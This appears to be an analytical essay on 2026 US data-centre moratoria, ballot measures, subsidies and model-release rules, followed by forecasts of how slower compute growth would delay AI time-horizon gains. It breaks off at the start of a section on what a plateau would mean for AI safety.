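On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause permitting for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts (MW) or more. The pause lasts until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

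Developers have ways around the order. It doesn't cover local permits, or applications that the department had already judged complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A company could also plan a site just under 50 MW. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is less than 1.5% of what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will spend this year.

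The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). It would freeze permits for data centres of 20 MW or more, create separate electricity and water rates for them, and set renewable-energy and labour standards. A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said that an order was the fastest way to act. On 2 December the bill had not yet reached her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). The state's business council opposes it. The head of a construction union told reporters that he objected only to the freeze, because it would mean less work for his members (News From The States).

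| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of pause | Until the study ends, perhaps a year | One year | About 18 months, to November 2027 |
| What could continue | Complete applications, and projects needing only local approval | Projects already under construction, and renewals | No exemption for a disputed site in Jay |
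| Status in December 2026 | In force | Passed, unsigned | Vetoed in April |

Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval* is the source for the exemptions in the New York bill, and the policy-tracking firm MultiState is the source for the end date of Maine's proposed pause. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the pause because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres.

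Texas matters far more to AI than either state. It has more working data centres than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Ten months later he told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data-centre projects until companies had completed audits of their effects on the grid and water supply. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him in November 2026, has promised to go further and stop all new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents, including proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water.

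Most of the restrictions already in force come from towns and counties. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data-centre construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). These pauses are mostly meant to give officials time to write standards, but each new set of rules adds time and expense, and developers now have to lobby hundreds of local governments. Permanent bans are rarer. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, 88% of voters approved one (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In April, the Wisconsin city of Port Washington, which already has a large data-centre project that President Trump supports, voted about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

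### Counting blocked projects

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centres worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Many writers have repeated the figure, including Zafar (2026) in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. The Week's *The data center backlash* also repeats it but describes the projects as "blocked or canceled", a much stronger claim.

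Delayed projects make up much of such totals. In its first report, published in 2025, Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If the same proportions held in 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion, and the rest might still open, but late.

The dollar values also come from developers' own announcements, which often cover several years of building. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so a refusal in one county may not set them back much. The count is good evidence that resistance is common, but it doesn't show how much computing power was lost.

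### Shrinking subsidies

State legislators used to compete for data centres, but they now propose fewer incentives. Tim Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found that about 98 of 308 earlier bills (32%) offered new or larger incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 did (11%). *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts 47 measures enacted by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives and twelve required studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

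Only about one bill in ten became law, and one in thirty imposed new regulations. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much.

Texas exempts data centres from its 6.25% sales tax, and James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there in November, wants to end the exemption. Its projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion. If 70% of that goes on servers and other hardware, the tax would add about $1.7 billion, or a little over 4%. The owner would pay the tax again whenever it replaced the chips. But chips improve by 49% a year in computing per dollar, so by this rough calculation a month or two of hardware progress would offset the tax.

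### What the polls asked

About 71% of American adults oppose building data centres in their area and barely a quarter are in favour, according to a 2026 Gallup survey reported in The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. In an August University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters in the state, 41% strongly opposed a data centre in their own community, 16% somewhat opposed one, 30% were in favour and 14% didn't know. About two thirds of those with an opinion were against, close to Gallup's national result.

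Opinion was more evenly divided a year earlier. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Pollsters worded their questions differently, so the exact size of the fall is unknown, but wording alone probably does not explain a drop from 44% to about 25%.

All three polls asked about a data centre near the respondent's home. None asked whether the country should have fewer data centres or whether companies should stop making AI more capable. Many people might want data centres built in another county and still want to use AI chatbots. Bernard reports that dislike of AI itself motivates some campaigners, but it is almost absent from state bills, which deal with water, noise and electricity prices.

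### The November midterms

On 3 November voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock counts thirteen states with direct votes, evidently using different criteria. In Ohio, ten cities and villages amended their charters to keep out the largest data centres, several with more than 70% of the vote.

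Candidates who promised restrictions also did well. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) names new Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas who have promised pauses, and Ruddock adds Maine's. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions with little success.

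Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence of opposition than the candidates' victories. Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. But this was a bad election for Republicans generally, and the party's national leaders back the industry, so the pattern could have appeared even if no voter had cared about data centres. Ruddock accepts that groceries, petrol prices and immigration enforcement mattered too. The local votes are also biased, because opponents put measures on the ballot where they expect to win.

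### Whether projects stop or move

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore paused data centres before any American state did, and their experience differed.

From about 2021, Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the informal freeze with a rule that new data centres must provide their own generation or storage.

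Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, with small allocations for efficient designs. Developers moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 MW in 2021 and more than 1,000 MW three years later, counting sites that companies were still building or planning. Cheap land and the worldwide boom also contributed, but given the timing and the distance of only a few miles, Singapore's restrictions almost certainly pushed some development to Johor.

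The Dutch pauses had a more lasting effect on the largest sites. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped approvals for about a year from 2019, then allowed building within limits. In 2022 the national government restricted the biggest data centres to a few areas in the north. Meta abandoned a campus planned for Zeewolde that year but kept expanding elsewhere.

AI training should be easier to move than the cloud services that filled Singapore and Dublin with data centers, because training runs don't have to respond to users instantly. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) doubts that state governments will override local bans on something so unpopular, but its title suggests that developers turned away by one state can try another. *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026) reports that critics of New York's bill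 fear losing investment in this way. Moving takes time, though, because the new site needs its own grid connection, and American export controls make it harder to put the most advanced chips in some countries.

All three pauses covered small countries with willing neighbours. Refusals by many American states at once would be more serious. Annual additions of AI computing have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To stop that growth, refusals would have to block 60% of what companies would otherwise install (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6). If Texas halted a quarter of American construction and none of it moved elsewhere, growth in American additions would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.9-fold for a year. Most of the effect would come in 2028 or later, since large data centres take two or three years to build and projects under construction generally continue.

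### Rules for the models

A government can stop a company from selling a model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

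These actions delayed sales but did not interrupt training. If Anthropic had lost all its revenue for the 19 days, the loss would have been about $3.4 billion at July's run rate of $65 billion a year. Its actual loss was probably much smaller, since it could still sell its older models. A 30-day wait before each release would delay every release by the same 30 days without slowing the rate of progress. The larger risk is to investors' confidence, because lenders can't easily price the chance that officials will withdraw a product overnight.

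*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three broader proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Would it limit growth in capability? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator blocked a model |
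| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Indirectly, by delaying sales |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Yes, because the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit growth in AI capability, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow 32-fold before the limits applied. The draft bill has one Republican supporter. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January would have to be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto it until 2029.

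Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to impose a nationwide moratorium on AI data centres until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and labour protections. Bernard calls it one of the most severe proposals in the country. If it passed, it could stall AI scaling, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state, but Congress has not enacted even the milder data-centre bills it is considering.

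### Limits that developers set themselves

Two leading developers proposed holding back on the same day, 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably act as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and as a trial it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The training delay is much shorter than the 18-month pauses that states have considered, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

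OpenAI's proposal could have a larger effect but depends on its rivals' agreement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity. Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit on perplexity could redirect spending without reducing it.

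An agreement to slow down would also carry legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Until a court or regulator settles the question, companies take a legal risk if they plan a slowdown together. A company that slows down alone avoids that risk but lets competitors catch up.

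### Why governments still support AI

The federal government wants more data centres. *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026) describes the president urging communities to accept them for the jobs and tax revenue. The White House has also tried to address complaints about electricity bills with a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centres should pay for the power and grid equipment they need. On 23 July Rowe (2026), in *WATCH LIVE*, expected Trump to announce that 23 governors had signed it. *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argues that the president already has the legal power to override state moratoria. Trump has not yet tested this argument in court, and he would lose political support by using such powers against popular local bans.

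Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centres than jobs. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that they create local jobs, but fewer than industry advocates claim. The property tax they pay can transform a small community. A resident of rural Georgia told Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that one data centre would generate more property tax than everyone in his county combined. Another Georgia community, which lost its largest employer and 70% of its tax base, is trying to attract one. Developers can turn to places like these when richer suburbs refuse.

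Rivalry with China gives national politicians a reason to support AI even when voters dislike data centers. Abbott argued in 2025 that America must stay at the front of the AI revolution. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (August 2026) suggested that opposition to data centers could slow the country's race for AI supremacy. The rivalry argument is likely to last longer for AI than it did for Apollo, because China is still competing.

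The armed forces are another powerful customer. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and aims for it to begin operating by October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). But military demand doesn't protect every developer. When Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

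### One vote or hundreds of decisions

Congress ended the Super Collider by refusing to fund it in a single year, but no single American vote now decides the future of AI data centres. If a developer plans 20 sites, each with an independent 70% chance of approval, it will usually get between 10 and 18 of them and has almost no chance of losing all 20. A single project with the same odds has a 30% chance of ending with nothing. Separate decisions therefore make some rejections almost certain but a complete stop very unlikely.

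That protection weakens if the decisions are linked. Nearly every local vote in November went the same way, and governors of both parties had turned against new data centres within a few months. If a price shock or an accident led many states to refuse at once, the 20 decisions would be closer to a single decision. Congress could have the same effect by pausing construction everywhere or by overriding the states that pause it.

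Polls, votes and bill counts are most useful for predicting where developers will meet resistance. The Texas poll found a majority against local data centres in August, and the state stopped issuing permits in September. They are much less useful for predicting elections, since the same poll showed Abbott leading Hinojosa. They are even less useful for predicting computing power, which depends on how long pauses last, what they exempt and how much construction moves elsewhere. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* notes that city restrictions matter less than state bans. Better signs of a slowdown would be a fall in national capacity under construction, or several large states extending their pauses beyond the first year.

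## How much slower AI would advance if computing power grew more slowly

A bond-market scare or a run of refused permits would slow AI by limiting computing power, but developers could keep looking for better methods and use AI systems to help. Estimates of the slowdown differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how far better methods would make up for missing chips.

### What a time horizon measures

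Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives an AI model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

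A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon cannot do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because the tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project.

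The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks and reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

### From chips to longer tasks

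Whitfill and colleagues link time horizon to computing power in a short derivation. They first assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth from better methods)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fivefold growth a year is a rate of ln 5 ≈ 1.6, and half that rate is about 2.2-fold growth a year.

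For the growth from better methods, Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of research:

growth from better methods ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (gain from methods so far)^β

More experiments raise the top of the fraction. The bottom grows as researchers use up the easier ideas. If experimental compute rises steadily, the two sides settle into balance. Were methods to improve too slowly, the top would pull ahead and speed them up, and were they to improve too quickly, the bottom would slow them down. In the long run, therefore,

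growth from better methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

A developer usually expands training and experiments together. If both grow at the same rate, the two formulas combine into one:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

Time horizons and computing power both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

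Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of γ ≈ 0.45 and λ ÷ β ≈ 0.95 for OpenAI. With compute growing fivefold a year, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles about every six months, close to the seven months METR measured over that period.

### What the evidence supports

If the derivation is right, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families that each come in several sizes. They had 30 data points, each pairing a model with a test. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran METR's tasks on Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

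A single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between model families and tests. The largest models fell slightly below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest version. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The fitted slope implies that doubling training compute with the same methods lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

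This supports the link between training compute and time horizon over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. It doesn't test whether better methods depend on chips, because the methods within each family were the same. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, because it rests on only two families and the line may bend at the top. When they let it bend, the fit improved to 97.2%, and the delay a slowdown would cause in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

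### A forecast from OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They projected its future compute from the company's own spending forecast to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

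In that forecast, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. It reaches 80% reliability on them seven years later than the old trend implied. Delays are greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because models reach the easier milestones before the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues' projected dates already look too late, because time horizons now double about twice as fast as in the trend they started from, and OpenAI has raised its spending plans. But the proportional rule can still be used with newer figures.

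### What flat spending would buy

Much of the growth in computing power for the largest AI training systems has come from spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 chips. By 2024 leading developers were training on about 100,000 chips, each more than three times as fast, for about 14 times as much computing power. These systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build. Crusoe planned its Abilene campus in Texas for 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion for the computing equipment and buildings.

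Developers have therefore been getting about 14 times as much compute every two years for about 6 times the cost. The difference, a factor of roughly 2.2, comes from chips and data centres getting better value. If spending stopped growing, only that factor would remain:

ln 2.2 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.30

If spending stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall to a little under a third of its recent rate. Epoch AI's current figures imply a larger cut, to about a quarter, since they put growth at 5.2-fold a year, of which 1.49-fold comes from more computing power per dollar.

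Spending on training systems can't keep growing at the old pace for long. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, roughly a fifth of what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together will spend on all their capital projects in 2026. A 2030 system would cost about $770 billion, more than that combined total. A developer could raise that much only if AI had become far more profitable.

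If developers built the $140 billion systems, training compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If they then held their budgets flat, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years at 1.4-fold a year, close to the historical improvement in compute per dollar, or 19 years at Epoch AI's faster recent figure. Competition could also reduce Nvidia's large profit margins on chips, but that would be a one-time saving, worth perhaps three years of progress at the slower pace.

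### The limited supply of text

Each extra dollar spent on pretraining may also improve models less than before, because developers are running short of good text. Larger models need more text. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computing but requires about three to six times as much text per parameter used.

By one set of estimates from 2025, a training run using the whole planned Abilene campus would ideally need about 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, and much of it was junk that developers filter out. For models released in 2025, Alibaba disclosed a training set of 36 trillion tokens and Meta disclosed one of 40 trillion.

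Developers can train a model on the same text several times. About five passes work nearly as well as fresh text, and up to 15 are still somewhat useful. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, half the ideal amount. A $140 billion system in 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over a training set more than twice as large as the published ones.

These figures are rough, and a shortage of text has not yet stopped progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen unusually fast since early 2026. Developers can also add text written by AI models, or train on video. Reinforcement learning needs less human writing, since the model learns from its own attempts. If text did become a serious limit, though, γ would fall as compute rose, as it does in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, where it makes the delays much longer.

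### How long until month-long tasks

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly six times the present 27-hour horizon. Reaching a 167-hour horizon would take about 2.6 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 27)), or about nine months at 3.6 months each. The table shows how long it would take from November 2026 if compute grew more slowly, under two assumptions about what slows down.

| Growth in compute | If all progress slows in step | If only the pre-2025 pace slows |
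|---|---|---|
| Continues on trend | 9 months | 9 months |
| Halves | 19 months | 13 months |
| Falls to 30% (flat spending, from training-system costs) | 32 months | 15 months |
| Falls to 24% (flat spending, from Epoch AI's figures) | 39 months | 16 months |

The rule that AI progress slows in step with compute growth comes from Whitfill and colleagues. The last column instead assumes that compute drove only the older trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, and that whatever has sped up progress since then would continue without extra chips. With flat spending, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks sometime between early 2028 and early 2030, depending on which assumption is closer to the truth.

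Both columns assume that the slowdown starts at once, that spending on training and experiments falls equally, and that chips keep improving at the same rate. In practice, projects under construction would keep adding computing power for a year or two, so the early effect would be smaller.

Which column applies depends on why progress sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at a historical average of about 210 days, falling to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It is now about 110 days. Compute growth did not speed up to match, so the same growth in compute now accompanies about twice as much growth in time horizon. The derivation by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that both growth rates are constant, but the rate for time horizon no longer is.

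One explanation is reinforcement learning. While it used a small share of a company's chips, the company could increase its use severalfold without buying many more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of compute spending and could grow only as fast as the total. METR's November figures still show tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared. If it comes, AI will take more than nine months to reach month-long tasks, even with no cut in spending.

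### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

The other explanation is that AI systems now do a useful share of AI research. This bears on Whitfill and colleagues' weakest assumption, that chips rather than researchers limit the search for better methods. In an appendix they relax it, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research input and compute for one third. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

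Human staff make little difference because their numbers grow slowly, but AI researchers could multiply much faster. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year to offset a halving of compute growth, and nearly 20-fold a year to offset a freeze in spending. The formula also assumes that adding researchers always helps, however few chips each one has.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two models fit the data but have opposite implications. In the baseline model, labour and compute can replace each other. The second model takes into account that experiments must get larger as frontier models do, and in it extra labour helps little without extra chips.

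METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

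METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it is quite unsure. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic's pace would then be about 1.2 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

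This is the best available evidence that extra research labour can speed up progress without extra growth in compute. It is weaker evidence about a compute freeze, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year during the period METR studied. If AI's help multiplies whatever pace compute growth allows, halving that growth would bring Anthropic back to about its 2024–25 pace (1.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95), and a freeze would leave it at less than half that pace.

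Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar distinction. He argues that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest view, that research can go no faster than its supply of chips allows. A shortage of compute could still begin to limit progress later, as AI does more of the work. He also points out that some better methods may work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have trouble finding them without larger training runs. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fit that concern, since the gain from better methods depended on the scale of training.

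AI agents that do research also need chips, because writing code and planning experiments use inference compute. A company with a fixed supply of chips could run more agents only by making its models use less compute or by taking chips from customers and experiments. More capable models would still add research labour, because each agent could do more with the same chips.

Some research work is also hard to automate. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and AI makes that part instant, their output can at most double. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing what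 to study would matter most if chips were scarce, because researchers could run fewer experiments.

Given this evidence, the slower column of the table is too pessimistic as a central estimate for the next year or two, because AI is already adding research labour and would keep doing so during a freeze. I would put less weight on the faster column for later years, when a fixed stock of chips would have to support many more experiments and AI agents.

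### Short delays and distant forecasts

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets AI progress back two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The proportional rule may explain why the effect is so small, since total research compute hardly changes while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

A lasting cut in compute growth would delay AI progress more and more over time. If all progress slowed in proportion, halving compute growth would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about nine months and year-long tasks by about 22 months.

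Expert surveys give much later dates for broader abilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), assuming it happens this century. The panel answered before METR published its November findings, and the question covered far more than software tasks.

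A forecast that puts the decisive advances in AI around 2050 has to allow for slower growth in compute, because fivefold growth every year until then would multiply training compute by more than a million billion. A stall in 2028 would affect most of the years such a forecast covers, but would have little effect on a forecast that puts those advances in 2027.

### How these forecasts could fail

The 27-hour starting point could be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the earlier results, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of up to that size in the 27-hour figure, month-long tasks could be 5 to 14 months away on the current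 trend, or 21 to 57 months away if spending were flat and all progress slowed proportionally.

Each tenfold increase in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Llama and Qwen models were probably working on tasks near the easy end, so the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured may not hold for tasks that last weeks.

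Benchmarks could also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months to close at the present pace, or three years at half that pace. Naam adds that the gap has been growing. Epoch AI also finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

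A company short of chips could shift some of its research compute from experiments to training. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that a tenth of research compute goes to training. Raising that share to 30% would triple training compute and cut compute for experiments by about a fifth. By their formula, this would add about as much progress as a year under a spending freeze, but the company could do it only once.

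The forecasts could be too optimistic about hardware, because they assume that chips' performance per dollar will keep improving 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year after spending stops growing. Chipmakers fund that improvement from sales, and AI now accounts for much of the demand for their most advanced products, so flat AI spending could slow it. If performance per dollar improved only 1.2-fold a year, flat spending would cut the growth of compute to about a ninth of its recent rate. If all AI progress slowed in proportion, AI would take about seven years to become able to do month-long tasks.

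Even short-range forecasts by specialists have been unreliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from harder tasks.

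## What a plateau would mean for AI safety

Slower growth in computing power would give people more time to develop and apply safeguards before AI with dangerous capabilities arrives. Whether AI also became safer would depend on how they used that time. A financial crash could deprive safety work of money, staff and public attention, and some stalls could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

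### Three ways a stall could play out

In the mildest case, spending stalls while methods keep improving. Progress that recently took one year would then take roughly two to four, so dangerous capabilities would still arrive, only later. The full slowdown might take a while to appear. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of AI training budgets, one reader guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its rate, partly because companies would learn to use their existing resources better.

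In a plateau, the best models stop improving for years. A shortage of money probably wouldn't cause this by itself, because researchers can keep finding better methods on a fixed budget. Researchers would also have to run out of better methods, or governments would have to restrict AI development almost everywhere.

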